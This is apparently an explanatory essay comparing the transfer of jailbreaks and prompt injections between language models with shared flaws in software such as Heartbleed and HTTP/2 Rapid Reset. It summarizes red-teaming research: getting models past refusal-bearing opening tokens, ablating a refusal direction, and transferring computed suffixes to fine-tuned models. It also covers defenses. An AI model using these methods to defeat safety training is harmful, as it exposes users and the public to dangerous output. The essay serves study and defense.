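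The second weakness is that refusals generalize less widely than abilities. A model learns to read many languages, codes and formats from its pre-training text, but its safety training covers a much narrower range. It may refuse a harmful request in plain English and answer the same request in an encoded form. Attacks on the first weakness should transfer more widely, because almost every assistant has to follow instructions and also refuse some of them, while a coded request works only on a model that can decode it. This fits Angell and colleagues' finding that personas transfer better than ciphers, since a persona exploits the conflict between aims and a cipher exploits the gap in safety training.

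Xiangyu Qi and colleagues at Princeton explain more exactly why agreeable openings are so effective. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, presented in 2025, they found that safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of an answer. A model that begins with a refusal naturally continues it, so training can produce safe answers while changing little after the opening. An attacker who gets the model past those first tokens without a refusal may then face almost no further safeguards. The suffix search of 2023 targets these opening tokens.

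Qi and colleagues trained models to recover after starting a harmful response, which helped against several kinds of attack. O'Regan (2025), in *Why it's so easy to jailbreak AI chatbots*, reports that this training can make a model less useful, and that one of the researchers, Prateek Mittal, doesn't consider it sufficient by itself. If only some companies adopt it, models that once shared a weakness could come to differ in how vulnerable they are.

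Models may also refuse by a similar internal mechanism. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) found that removing the refusal direction largely disabled refusal in 13 open chat models. Chang and colleagues repeated this on 12 models of their own. Removing each model's own direction raised the average share of plain harmful requests that the models did not refuse from 26% to 94%. A direction taken from another pre-training run had almost no effect until they rotated it to fit, after which it had 90% of the effect of the model's own direction.

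Those runs nevertheless failed on different jailbreaks. Two models can apparently refuse by much the same mechanism and still have different weaknesses, because a jailbreak's success depends on whether it triggers that mechanism in each model. When two runs responded differently to a prompt, the one whose representation lay further along the refusal direction tended to refuse more often, but the corrected correlation was only 0.36 at the layer the researchers had chosen in advance, and 0.10 when they used each model's own best layer.

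### How safety training separates models

Meade and colleagues' suffixes had little effect on models with preference training, which suggests that the method of safety training can block transfer. But preference training alone doesn't ensure protection. Chang and colleagues found that OLMo 2 1B, a small open model from Ai2, failed to refuse their jailbreak prompts 25% of the time after training on example answers and 39% of the time after further preference training. Rewarding answers that people find helpful can weaken refusals unless the training also rewards refusing.

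The effect of a training method also depends on what the model learned before. In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) made copies of a partly trained 1-billion-parameter model and trained each further on 500 million tokens of a different kind of text. One copy received ordinary web text, and another received text about safety, such as harmful drafts with criticism and revisions. They then trained all the copies on the same example answers, after which the copies refused harmful requests at nearly the same rate.

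The copies diverged after identical preference training. The refusal rate fell by 32 percentage points for the copy that had last seen web text and by 24 for the copy that had last seen safety text. The safety text helped preserve refusals only if it came at the end of pre-training. Lu and colleagues measured refusals of plain harmful requests, so the experiment doesn't show whether the copies would share jailbreaks. It does suggest that the effects of data and training method depend on each other, so neither can be assigned a fixed share of the responsibility.

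Chang and colleagues tested the effect of safety data more directly. For three of their pre-training runs, they replaced the safety examples, about 13% of the first stage of post-training, with the same number from other public collections. They then compared the new models with the originals on two sets of jailbreaks.

| What the two models share | All jailbreaks | WildJailbreak prompts | Templates written by people |
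| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pre-training run and safety data | 0.985 | 0.987 | 0.983 |
| Safety data, but not the run | 0.814 | 0.854 | 0.773 |
| Run, but not the safety data | 0.558 | 0.390 | 0.821 |

Across all the jailbreaks, replacing the safety data changed the pattern of failures far more than repeating the pre-training did. Nearly all of that difference came from the WildJailbreak prompts. The original safety data included almost 50,000 examples from WildJailbreak's training set, so the original models had been trained on similar attacks and the models with the replacement data had not. On the human-written templates, replacing the safety data changed the pattern slightly less than repeating the pre-training did.

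Two companies that train on the same jailbreak examples may therefore share many of the gaps those examples leave, at least for similar attacks. Open developers can use the same public collections, while leading companies keep much of their safety data private. This could help explain why transfer varies so much between targets. However, the experiment replaced only the examples and kept the training method and the later preference stage the same.

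### Do capable models converge anyway?

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, argue that models become alike because they all model the same world. A model that has to perform many tasks has fewer workable ways to represent its input than a model with few tasks, and a larger model is more likely to find a representation that suits all its tasks. Angell and colleagues apply the idea to jailbreaks and regard their transfer between models as a sign of a deeper flaw in representations, not merely of safety training that fails to generalize.

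Models make many of the same mistakes on ordinary questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) studied more than 350 models and found that, on one leaderboard, when two models both answered a question wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Random mistakes on four-option questions would match a third of the time. Models from the same company or with the same architecture had more errors in common, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they shared neither. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Struber and colleagues, 2025) used a measure that adjusts for the agreement expected from accuracy alone, and also found that mistakes became more similar as models improved.

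Some of this agreement may come from the questions. One wrong option is often more plausible than the others, and if the answer key is wrong, accurate models will all appear to make the same mistake. The link to jailbreaks is also uncertain. Facts about the world can lead models to the same answer to a chemistry question, but companies decide which chemistry questions a chatbot should refuse, and their decisions differ. Convergence could explain why many models understand the same story or persona, while safety training determines whether they recognize it as a cover for a harmful request.

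Chang and colleagues' results give the hypothesis mixed support. They compared models of three sizes with Ai2's finished OLMo 2 1B, which had similar post-training. The correlation rose from 0.32 at 150 million parameters to 0.44 at 300 million and 0.67 at 1 billion. Some of that rise may have other causes, because the finished model also has 1 billion parameters and the smallest models refused so rarely that their results had less room to vary. Correlations between separate runs on the same data barely changed with size, at 0.78, 0.77 and 0.81. All of these models are very small by 2026 standards, so much larger ones could still converge strongly.

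### Changing one ingredient at a time

Chang and colleagues have run part of the experiment that would separate the causes. They varied the pre-training data, the training run and the safety data, but every model had the same architecture and none of the comparisons tested distillation. They also used a fixed collection of jailbreaks, whereas an attacker would tune a new prompt against one model and then try it on another. Such a prompt might depend more on the first model's peculiarities.

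A fuller version could combine two architectures with two sets of data that overlap as little as possible. Three runs of each combination would make 12 pre-training runs. Researchers would then apply two kinds of safety training to separate copies of each model, making 24 models. Testing all the combinations matters because Lu and colleagues found that the effect of one ingredient can depend on another. Researchers would search for jailbreaks on each model separately and try the successful ones on the other 23. To test ancestry, they could train extra copies on harmless answers from one of the 24 models and check whether attacks on those copies transfer better to that model than to the rest.

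The main obstacle is the cost of computing. Chang and colleagues cite a project that trained ten models with 7 billion parameters each, using about 15,000 graphics processor hours per model. At that rate, 12 runs would take about 180,000 processor hours, not counting safety training or attacks. A leading AI company could easily afford this, but the models would still be far smaller than the ones it sells.

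## What did Heartbleed show about software that everyone shares?

Engineers dealt with flaws shared by many systems long before language models existed. The best-known case is Heartbleed, a bug in OpenSSL, a free software library that encrypts internet connections. A library is ready-made code that other programs use. Apache and Nginx, the two most popular web server programs in 2014, both relied on OpenSSL for secure connections, so one mistake in it exposed a large share of the web at once.

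### A missing check

Either end of an encrypted connection can send a short message, called a heartbeat, to find out whether the other end is still there. The message contains some data and a number giving the data's length, and the receiver sends the same data back. Durumeric, Kasten and colleagues explain in *The Matter of Heartbleed* (2014) that OpenSSL did not check the stated length against the real one. If a message contained five bytes of data but gave the length as 60,000, OpenSSL sent back the five bytes and whatever came after them in the server's memory. Each message could return up to about 64 kilobytes.

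That memory could contain passwords, other users' private data, or the secret key a server uses to prove its identity. A simple fix now makes OpenSSL discard any heartbeat whose stated length is greater than the length of its data.

The mistake was in OpenSSL's code, not in the idea of a heartbeat. Other libraries, including GnuTLS, NSS and Bouncy Castle, either discarded malformed heartbeats, as the published standard requires, or didn't support heartbeats at all. Microsoft's web server, mail server and database were also safe, but Durumeric and colleagues found 195 vulnerable websites that ran Microsoft's web server, because their owners had put a separate, vulnerable product in front of it to handle encryption.

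### Exposure and repair

OpenSSL's developers disclosed the bug on April 7, 2014, two years after releasing the first version that contained it. Many sites installed the fix before anyone could count them, so Durumeric and colleagues had to estimate how many of the million most popular websites had been vulnerable. Two days after the disclosure, 60% of the sites with secure connections still supported heartbeats, and 91% of those ran server programs known to be affected, which gives an upper limit of about 55%. Some of these sites may have used an older, safe version of OpenSSL, so the researchers calculated a lower limit of 24% by counting only sites with other features introduced in the same version as heartbeats.

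At least 44 of the 100 most popular websites were vulnerable to Heartbleed. Researchers also identified 74 kinds of vulnerable devices and software packages, including printers, firewalls, security cameras and a cash register system for pizza shops.

Only five of the top 100 sites were still vulnerable after 22 hours, and none after 48. Among the top million sites, 11% of those using HTTPS were vulnerable after two days and 3% after almost two months. Kudelski Security's *Heartbleed lets patch the internet* (2014) reports that a scan of the whole internet from April 10 to 13 found about 1.5 million vulnerable machines out of 30 million that accepted secure web connections. More than half of the machines that Durumeric and colleagues still found vulnerable by April 24 were devices such as printers and firewalls, many of which their owners probably couldn't repair at the time.

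Even after a server's software was repaired, an attacker who had copied its secret key could still impersonate the server until its owner replaced the key and the certificate that authenticates it. Within a month, owners had repaired 73% of the machines that were vulnerable on April 9, but only 10% of the vulnerable sites had new certificates, and 14% of those sites kept the old key.

It isn't known whether anyone exploited Heartbleed before the disclosure. Durumeric and colleagues found no sign of it in the traffic records of four networks, though the records had gaps. The first attack in those records came less than 22 hours after the disclosure, and attempts from almost 700 sources followed. Some companies knew about the bug before the disclosure. A Google employee discovered it in March, and Google repaired its own servers 17 days before the disclosure. Cisco and the makers of Ubuntu,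 a version of the Linux operating system, learned of it when the public did.

### The monoculture argument

Eleven years earlier, seven security experts had warned about flaws of this kind in *CyberInsecurity*, a report on Microsoft (Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2003). They argued that the dominance of Windows endangered society because most of the world's computers were vulnerable to the same attacks at the same time. They cited an estimate that Windows made up 94% of the operating systems sold to US consumers in 2002. The report's publisher was a trade association that had long criticized Microsoft's market power, but the argument doesn't depend on which company is dominant.

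Geer and colleagues distinguish between redundancy and diversity. A hospital with two identical generators has redundancy, which protects it if one breaks down at random but not if a defect stops every generator of that model. Computer worms, which spread by themselves from machine to machine, exploit such shared defects. An extra computer with the same flaw only gives a worm another machine to infect, so protection has to come from diversity, which means using different kinds of software.

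A small calculation shows what diversity changes. Suppose there are five systems, and each has a 5% chance of containing a serious flaw. If five teams wrote them separately and their mistakes are independent, the chance that all five are flawed is

0.05⁵ ≈ 0.0000003

or about 3 in 10 million. If all five run the same code, the chance is 5%. The expected number of flawed systems is the same in both cases, 5 × 0.05 = 0.25.

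| Flawed systems | Five independent programs | Five copies of one program |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 77.4% | 95% |
| One | 20.4% | 0% |
| Two | 2.1% | 0% |
| Three or four | 0.12% | 0% |
| All five | 0.00003% | 5% |

Diversity therefore doesn't reduce the average damage, but it makes losing everything less likely and losing one system more likely. This helps if the remaining systems can take over the work of the one that fails. But if all five hold copies of the same secret, diversity makes the secret less safe, because an attacker needs only one flawed system, and the chance that at least one is flawed rises from 5% to 23%.

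Shared code also gives attackers more reason to look for flaws. If finding a flaw takes six months, an attacker can break into five systems in that time when they all run the same code, but needs two and a half years when each runs a different program. Garcia, Bessani and colleagues (2013) point out in *Analysis of OS Diversity for Intrusion Tolerance* that a long search also gives defenders time to repair the first flaw before the attacker finds the last.

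Geer returned to the subject soon after the Heartbleed disclosure, in Lawfare's *Heartbleed as Metaphor*. He called the bug a common-mode failure, meaning that a single fault had caused many systems to fail in the same way. But he didn't think OpenSSL was widespread enough to be a monoculture on the scale of the internet, and he asked how much worse a flaw would be if it affected every user's computer as well as a fraction of the servers.

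### The case for sharing code

Scott Charney, Microsoft's chief security strategist, debated Geer in 2004 and objected to what he called "forced diversity". According to eWeek's *Security Experts Debate Danger of Computing Monoculture*, his main example was the Slammer worm of 2003, which infected far less than 1% of the machines on the internet but produced enough traffic to slow the network for others. Charney concluded that two operating systems wouldn't be enough and that the world might need millions. His objection is good where infected machines can harm the rest, but weaker for a bug like Heartbleed, because a server that used a different library didn't leak its memory no matter how many others did.

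The analyst Michael Gartenberg argued in InternetNews' *Diversity Not the Answer to Monoculture Computing* that any popular operating system attracts attackers, so the alternatives to Windows would become targets as they became more popular. He was probably right, but Geer was concerned with how many systems would fail together, and the calculation above already assumes that every system is equally likely to be flawed.

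Schneier (2010), who co-wrote the report, later raised more serious doubts in *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture*, giving three reasons why the comparison with a diseased crop is too simple. Computers with the same operating system still differ in their firewalls, settings and updates, which helps explain why the Storm worm reached at most 10 million of more than a billion possible victims. Diversity also costs money and requires expertise, and Schneier thought that one system configured by experts could be much safer than two run by people who know neither well. Finally, a company can afford only two or three alternatives, whereas a crop can have hundreds of varieties. He still considered monoculture dangerous, but thought it more important to invest in protecting existing systems.

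Anyone could inspect OpenSSL's code, but it is a poor example of another argument for shared code, that it gets more scrutiny because so many people depend on it. *The Human Side of Heartbleed*, by Schneier, describes how an unpaid volunteer, a German graduate student, made the mistake in 2011 and a British consultant approved the change. Durumeric and colleagues think a code review would probably have caught it, and note that OpenSSL received very little financial support although most websites' security depended on it.

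The other advantage is that one repair works for everyone. OpenSSL's developers released the corrected version on the day of the disclosure, whereas five libraries with separate flaws would have needed five repairs. Installing the repair on each machine took longer, but notifying people helped. When Durumeric and colleagues emailed the operators of machines that were still vulnerable, 39.5% had started repairs eight days later, compared with 26.8% of a randomly chosen group not yet contacted.

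Vendors can also add some diversity without writing a second program. Microsoft announced in 2006 that Windows Vista would scramble the arrangement of its code in memory, so that an attack relying on exact locations would fail on most machines. Geer took this as vindication, according to eWeek's *IT Wrestles with Microsoft Monoculture Myopia* (2006). Such scrambling wouldn't have stopped Heartbleed, which returned neighboring memory wherever it was.

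### Separate programs that fail together

The figure of 3 in 10 million holds only if the mistakes are independent, and even a little overlap makes it far too low. Suppose each of the five systems still has a 5% chance of being flawed, but they share one component that has a 1% chance of being flawed, and everything else is independent. The chance that all five fail is then slightly over 1%, about 32,000 times the earlier figure.

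Programs can share flaws even if they share no code. Engineers developed N-version programming in the hope that separately written programs would not share flaws. Several teams write the same program separately, the versions run side by side, and the system uses the majority answer. The Airbus A310 used two separately written programs to control parts of its wings. If they disagreed, the system disconnected and backup procedures took over.

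In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) tested whether such programs fail independently. They gave 27 students at two universities the same specification for the part of a missile defense system that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. The students worked alone, and each program had to pass 200 tests to be accepted. The researchers then ran all 27 programs on a million new cases and compared the results with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

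The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and even the worst was right 99% of the time. But two or more failed together on 1,255 cases, compared with about 126 expected from their individual failure rates if the failures were independent. Three or more failed together on 704 cases, compared with fewer than one expected. On two cases, eight programs failed at once.

Diversity still helped a great deal. A typical program failed on about 700 of the million cases. The published counts imply that if someone had picked three of the programs at random, at least two would have failed together on about 37 cases, a failure rate 19 times lower than that of one program. If the programs had failed independently, this would have happened on about one case in a million, a rate more than 600 times lower.

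The common mistakes were subtle. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is correct in theory but can give the wrong result when a computer rounds the numbers. Others, when checking whether three points lay on a straight line, forgot that the angle between them could be 180 degrees as well as zero. The students hadn't copied from classmates, since in the researchers' preliminary analysis every common fault appeared at both universities.

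Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem are harder than others, so different people make mistakes in the same places. They also suggest that ordinary testing may catch the unusual mistakes first and leave the common ones behind. If so, programs could have more similar flaws after testing than when they were first written.

The experiment used a single task and short programs, written mostly by people with little professional experience. Knight and Leveson said that the result might not extend to other programs and that N-version programming could still be worthwhile. Some of the method's supporters objected anyway, and the two researchers responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli argue that experiments can't establish that versions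 fail independently when software must almost never fail, and that it isn't safe to assume they do. The question has become practical again because language models have made extra versions of a program easy to produce, as The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) notes.

### A flaw in the common design

Separate teams can also introduce the same flaw by correctly following the same rules. HTTP/2 is a set of rules for how browsers and web servers communicate. It lets a browser cancel a request at any time without the server's agreement, which is useful when someone leaves a page before it has loaded. In 2023, attackers began sending enormous numbers of requests and canceling them immediately. The server used up its resources on requests that took the attackers almost no effort to send, and could become too busy to serve anyone else.

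This attack became known as Rapid Reset. *HTTP/2 Rapid Reset Vulnerability, CVE-2023-44487* (2023), a notice from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, describes the flaw as one in HTTP/2 itself and says attackers exploited it from August to October. Coopersmith's *CVE-2023-44487* (2023) alerted a security mailing list to an attack on "many implementations". Corgea's *HTTP/2 Stream Cancellation Attack* lists affected products from different organizations, including nginx, Tomcat, Node, Go, .NET, Envoy and Varnish.

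A website could escape Heartbleed by using another library, but switching between HTTP/2 products would have done little against Rapid Reset. eSecurity Planet's *‘Rapid Reset’ DDoS Attack Hits HTTP/2 Web Servers* reports that Cloudflare, a company that protects websites from such attacks, believed every product that used HTTP/2 was vulnerable. The attackers needed only about 20,000 hijacked machines.

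Cloudflare's claim may have been slightly too broad. Tenable's *CVE-2023-44487* links to a statement by HAProxy, which makes software for distributing web traffic, that the attack did not affect its product. The rules of HTTP/2 made the attack possible, but developers had some freedom in how their programs handled a flood of cancellations. The damage was also more limited than with Heartbleed, because the attack could make a site unavailable but not reveal its secrets.

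### Flaws that operating systems have in common

The examples so far don't show how often separate products have the same flaw. Garcia and colleagues studied this using a US government database of security flaws. They examined 2,270 flaws reported between 1994 and 2011 in 11 server operating systems, and counted how many affected both systems in each pair. The table covers only flaws that an attacker could exploit over a network, and excludes flaws in optional applications.

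| Pair of operating systems | Flaws in the first | Flaws in the second | Flaws in both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Windows 2000 and Windows 2003 | 183 | 138 | 85 |
| OpenBSD and FreeBSD | 62 | 90 | 33 |
| Debian and Red Hat | 28 | 69 | 13 |
| Solaris and Red Hat | 108 | 69 | 6 |
| Debian and Windows 2003 | 28 | 138 | 1 |
| OpenBSD and Debian | 62 | 28 | 0 |

Common ancestry makes a large difference to how many flaws two operating systems share. The two versions of Windows have much of their code in common, as do OpenBSD and FreeBSD. Debian and Red Hat are both versions of Linux, but their developers customize them, and they had fewer flaws in common than Garcia and colleagues expected. About a third of the 55 possible pairs of operating systems had no flaws in common. As with attacks on language models, the rate of overlap depends on the direction, since 46% of Debian's flaws also affected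 Red Hat but only 19% of Red Hat's affected Debian.

Few flaws affected many systems. Of the 180 that affected at least two, only seven affected four or more. The most widespread flaw affected six systems, three from the Windows family and three from the BSD family, and let an attacker disrupt how they track network connections. Developers often reuse networking code, so the flaw could come from copied code as well as common design.

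These counts may be too low, because the database doesn't always list every affected product. The entry for one flaw in a remote login program listed four systems but linked to pages from two others, Debian and Red Hat. Garcia and colleagues also cite Rajnovic's analysis of 2,356 US security notices, 21% of which concerned products from more than one vendor. That figure includes applications as well as operating systems.

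Even when two systems share a flaw, an attacker may have to write a different attack program for each. Garcia and colleagues assumed that the same attack would work on every system listed for a flaw, but acknowledged that this was pessimistic.

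## How far does the comparison with shared software hold for language models?

Heartbleed affected so many servers because they all ran the same code. The comparison with language models is close when many products send their requests to one model, looser when a company builds its own version of an open model, and often misleading when two companies train separate models, even by similar methods.

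### Products that call the same model

A company that wants a chatbot or an email assistant can pay a model's owner for access instead of training a model. The company writes instructions for the model, connects it to the company's tools and data, and sends each customer's request to the owner's service. If a thousand companies do this with one model, an attack on that model may work on all their products, as Heartbleed worked on every server with the faulty version of OpenSSL.

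A model's answers vary, though, so the same attack can succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. Suppose a prompt injection succeeds on 5% of attempts in every product. One attempt on each of 1,000 products would succeed on about 50 of them. After 60 independent attempts on each, it would have succeeded at least once on about 954. An attacker can therefore rely on the shared flaw only if they can try many times.

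Whether an attack succeeds can also depend on the task, instructions and tools around the model. In the 2026 prompt injection competition, participants broke Claude Opus 4.5 in only about a third of the main scenarios, although the model was the same in all of them. The setup also limits the damage an attack can do. For example, a chatbot that can only suggest recipes can't forward a user's emails.

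### Modified copies of an open model

Many companies start from an open model and fine-tune it, training it further on a smaller set of examples for a particular job. In *One Leak Away*, Tan, Wen and colleagues (2025) tested whether fine-tuned models inherit the original model's weaknesses. They fine-tuned eight safety-trained open chat models separately on five sets of harmless examples, such as math problems and programming tasks. The 40 new models still refused nearly all plain harmful requests.

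The researchers then computed attacks on the original models and tried them on the fine-tuned versions, which the simulated attacker could not inspect or query. A trained classifier judged whether each of 100 harmful requests succeeded, and the table gives the share that did, averaged over the five versions of each model.

| Original model | GCG computed on the fine-tuned version | GCG computed on the original | Tailored attack computed on the original |
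| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 2 7B | 47.4% | 24.4% | 69.6% |
| Llama 2 13B | 29.6% | 9.4% | 62.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | 34.8% | 12.4% | 75.8% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 43.8% | 17.2% | 89.0% |
| Baichuan 2 7B | 70.2% | 39.6% | 85.6% |

An ordinary suffix search on the original model was between a third and a little over half as successful as one on the fine-tuned version. The tailored attack did much better. In it, the attacker fine-tunes a few copies of the original model on unrelated tasks and records which jailbreaks still work on them. Those jailbreaks tend to move the original model's representations in a recognizable direction, so the attacker searches for prompts that push the representations further in that direction.

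Inheritance explains only part of the tailored attack's success. Prompts computed on one company's model often worked more than 60% of the time on fine-tuned versions of another company's model. The success rate was usually highest when the prompts were computed on the model from which the target was fine-tuned, but much of the remaining success evidently comes from a good search method.

Common later changes didn't remove the weakness. After further preference training, the tailored attack still succeeded on 54% to 76% of requests, depending on the model. Storing the weights at lower precision to save memory made little difference. *Simulated Ensemble Attack* (2025) reports something similar for models that accept images. Jailbreak images computed directly on a base model rarely worked on its fine-tuned versions, but an attack that simulated the effects of fine-tuning succeeded more than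 86.5% of the time, even on versions fine-tuned for safety, though only about half of the answers were toxic.

Tan and colleagues changed the models only lightly, with one pass through each set of examples. More extensive training can leave related models with different vulnerabilities. In *AnchorRep*, a paper mainly about a defense, Wertheizer, Himelstein and colleagues (2026) computed GCG suffixes on 20 open models and tested them on 19. Two of the targets, Intel's NeuralChat and Nous Research's Hermes 2 Pro, descend from Mistral 7B. Depending on the source model, suffixes worked 60% to 82% of the time on NeuralChat but only 8% to 19% of the time on Hermes. Suffixes from Mistral's chat model did no better on Hermes (12%) than those from Llama 2 (14%).

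Two other Mistral descendants, Starling and OpenChat, represent harmful prompts almost identically. Suffixes from either one worked on the other at least 73% of the time, compared with 28% to 58% for suffixes from the remaining models. So a common ancestor matters a great deal when two models have barely diverged, but may hardly matter once their developers have trained them differently.

The total risk depends on how many products are built from each open model and how many call each closed one. Tan and colleagues describe Llama 3 as widely adopted for customer service, document processing and programming, but they give no market shares. These products are difficult to count because their makers don't have to reveal which model each one uses.

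### Models trained separately

Models from different companies usually share no weights, so there is nothing like a faulty library to find and replace, but their failures still coincide. In Chang and colleagues' study of 150 small models, a prompt that reliably broke one model was 2.7 times as likely as the average prompt to reliably break another with different pre-training data, though those models had the same safety training.

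Prompt injection resembles the Rapid Reset attack on HTTP/2 because both exploit a common design, which for language models is the single channel for instructions and data. Any product that lets a model read strangers' emails has this problem, whoever trained the model. The gaps in safety training that some jailbreaks exploit are more like the mistakes in Knight and Leveson's experiment, where programmers who worked alone went wrong on the same difficult cases.

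Neither parallel is exact. HTTP/2 is a written standard, so engineers could identify the rule that made the attack possible, but nobody can identify the specific weights in a model that cause a jailbreak. AI companies are also less isolated from one another than Knight and Leveson's students were. They can use the same public safety examples, and some may train on answers from their competitors' models, so a flaw that two models share may sometimes have been copied rather than have arisen independently.

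### Finding and repairing a shared weakness

The practical differences are easiest to see side by side.

| What the products or models share | Closest software parallel | How to find out who is affected | Who can repair it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One hosted model | A shared library | List the products that use it, then test them | The model's owner, for all of them |
| An open model that each company modifies | A library built into many devices | Trace the ancestry, then test each version | Each company that modified it |
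| Only data, methods or design | A common standard, or similar mistakes by separate teams | Test every model | Each developer separately |

A server's owner could find out whether it was vulnerable to Heartbleed by checking its version of OpenSSL, and outsiders could scan for the flaw. A model's version number doesn't show whether a new jailbreak works on it, so someone has to try the prompt repeatedly and judge the answers. Even if 300 tries all fail, the true success rate could still be about 1%. Testing Tan and colleagues' 40 fine-tuned models 300 times each would take 12,000 answers for a single prompt, and a slightly reworded prompt might give a different result.

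The direction of transfer further complicates the list, because prompts that break a weaker model may not work on a more resistant one. This problem is rare with shared software, since a given version of a library usually either has a flaw or doesn't.

Knowing which model another was fine-tuned from can at least help testers decide which jailbreaks to try first. Tan and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the representations of Llama 2 7B to predict which of that model's jailbreaks would also work on a fine-tuned version the classifier hadn't seen. With representations from the deeper layers, the classifier was right about three-quarters of the time, which isn't accurate enough to rule out a jailbreak without testing it.

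A hosted model has an advantage over a library when a flaw needs fixing. Its owner can retrain it or add a filter, and every product that calls it gets the change without installing anything. After Heartbleed, by contrast, each server's owner had to install the corrected code. Dependence on one provider can therefore speed up the response to a shared failure, even though it also makes that failure possible.

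This advantage has limits. A provider may keep older models available without protecting them as well as newer ones, which would explain why GPT-3.5 remained much easier to attack than its successors. An update can also weaken a model's refusals by mistake, and the change would reach every customer as quickly as a fix would.

The developer of an open model cannot repair copies that others have already downloaded. The developer can release a safer version, but a company that wants the improvement has to repeat its fine-tuning on the new version and check that its product still works. Attackers can keep the old weights and use them to search for prompts that might work on products that haven't been updated.

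Repairs to models are also less certain to work. The length check added to OpenSSL removed Heartbleed completely, whereas safety training usually only makes an attack less likely to succeed. When Tan and colleagues took the common precaution of adding examples of refusals to the fine-tuning data, the success rate of their tailored attack fell from 67% to 52% on versions of Gemma 7B, but only from 70% to 67% on versions of Llama 2 7B.

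Their own defense worked better. Before fine-tuning, a company secretly reorders some of the model's internal units and rescales others in a way that leaves every answer unchanged. On four models, this reduced the attack's success rate to between 18% and 31%. This is slightly puzzling, because a text attack should work equally well on two models that give identical answers, as Gupta and colleagues' derivation shows. The benefit must come from the fine-tuning, which presumably changes a rescaled model differently. An attacker who knows about the defense could fine-tune several rescaled copies and look for prompts that work on all of them.

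### Would it help to make models less alike?

Diversity among models protects against prompt injection more than against jailbreaks. The victim of a prompt injection depends on a particular assistant, so one injection would harm fewer people if companies used models with unrelated weaknesses. But a jailbreaker who wants instructions for a crime can choose which model to attack, and needs only one capable model to provide them. More independent models give the jailbreaker more chances, just as five separately written programs are more likely to include a flawed one than five copies of the same program are.

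Wertheizer and colleagues tried to reduce transfer by making a model less like others. Their method, released in September 2026, compares the model with a second one, called the anchor, using centered kernel alignment (CKA). For a batch of prompts, let *K*₁ be a table of how similar the first model's representations of each pair of prompts are, and *K*₂ the same table for the anchor, both adjusted so that every row and column averages zero. Then

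CKA = tr(*K*₁*K*₂) / √(tr(*K*₁*K*₁) × tr(*K*₂*K*₂))

where tr(*K*₁*K*₂) is the sum of the products of matching entries. The result is 1 if both models arrange the prompts in the same way and close to 0 if their arrangements are unrelated.

The training lowers this number, mainly for harmful prompts. It also pushes the model's representations of those prompts toward refusal and is meant to keep the model's answers to harmless prompts unchanged. It needs only 30 harmful prompts and no examples of attacks, and it takes under half an hour on one graphics processor.

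The paper's most striking result, a fall in success from 51.3% to 1.8%, measures transfer across prompts, which is closer to universality than to transfer between models. The researchers attached 15 suffixes to 29 requests other than the ones they were computed for, using only Mistral 7B as the target. For transfer between models, they tried about 2,000 GCG suffixes from 20 open models on each of five targets. They corrected the automated judge's labels by hand.

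| Target | Success before the defense | Success after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral 7B | 36.0% | 1.1% |
| Vicuna 7B | 2.9% | 0.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 1.5% | 0.4% |
| Phi-3 Medium | 1.3% | 0.0% |
| Qwen 1.5 14B | 1.1% | 1.0% |

The improvement on Mistral is large. The other four models had little transfer to prevent, so their results provide much less evidence about how well the method works.

It is also doubtful that being different from other models is what protects Mistral. When Wertheizer and colleagues left out the CKA term and kept the rest of the training, transfer to Mistral still fell to zero. However, the model's refusals of harmless requests that merely sounded dangerous rose by 32 percentage points, compared with 4 when the term was included. The CKA term therefore seems to help limit unnecessary refusals, while other parts of the training can stop the attacks without it. In preliminary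 tests, using an unmodified copy of the same model as the anchor also reduced transfer. For Vicuna, the copy worked at least as well as a different anchor model against suffixes from most other models.

The paper's survey of existing models gave a similar result. Within a family, pairs with more similar representations had more transfer, with a rank correlation of 0.91 (0.78 with the unusual Hermes model included). Between families, the correlation was −0.34, so more similar pairs tended to have slightly less transfer. The between-family result is hard to reconcile with that of Angell and colleagues, who found that similar models tended to share weaknesses. The two teams used different models and measures, and Angell and colleagues compared representations of harmless prompts so that refusals wouldn't affect the result. Until someone resolves the disagreement, there is little reason to expect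 that making one company's model less similar to another's would prevent transfer between them.

Wertheizer and colleagues ran five kinds of attack on each of the five defended models, giving the attacker full access to the model. The defense lowered the success rate in 21 of the 25 cases and raised it in none. But an attack called TAP, which repeatedly rewrites a request in ordinary language, still succeeded 42% of the time on Llama 3, down from 50% without the defense. Attacks that directly altered the numbers representing the input succeeded 40% to 88% of the time on the two largest models. Nobody has yet tried an attack tuned to the defended model and its anchor together, which the paper lists as a limitation.

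The transferred attacks were all computed suffixes, which already work poorly against recent closed models. A test with readable attacks developed on other models would be more relevant to the products people use now. Even if the method were widely adopted, models might not become diverse, because two models pushed away from the same anchor could still resemble each other.

### Using transfer as an early warning

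Transfer can also help a defender. *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (Cai, Arunasalam and colleagues, May 2026) proposed trying each prompt on a tiny model before it reaches a large one. The tiny model writes 20 draft answers, and a version of Llama-Guard checks them for harmful content. If it flags at least four as unsafe, the system blocks the prompt. Otherwise, the system discards the drafts and passes the prompt to the large model.

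This takes advantage of the fact that attacks transfer best from well-protected models to weak ones. Even an occasional harmful draft is suspicious, because ordinary prompts almost never produce one. In N-version programming, failures that coincide defeat the purpose of having several programs, but here they signal an attack.

The researchers tested the system on jailbreaks computed on three large open models, using OPT-125M, which has only 125 million parameters, as the draft model. The system missed 32.4% fewer jailbreaks on average than Llama-Guard did when checking the prompt alone, and both handled 98% of harmless prompts correctly. The system usually reached a decision in about a second, while checking the large model's finished answer could take minutes in their setup.

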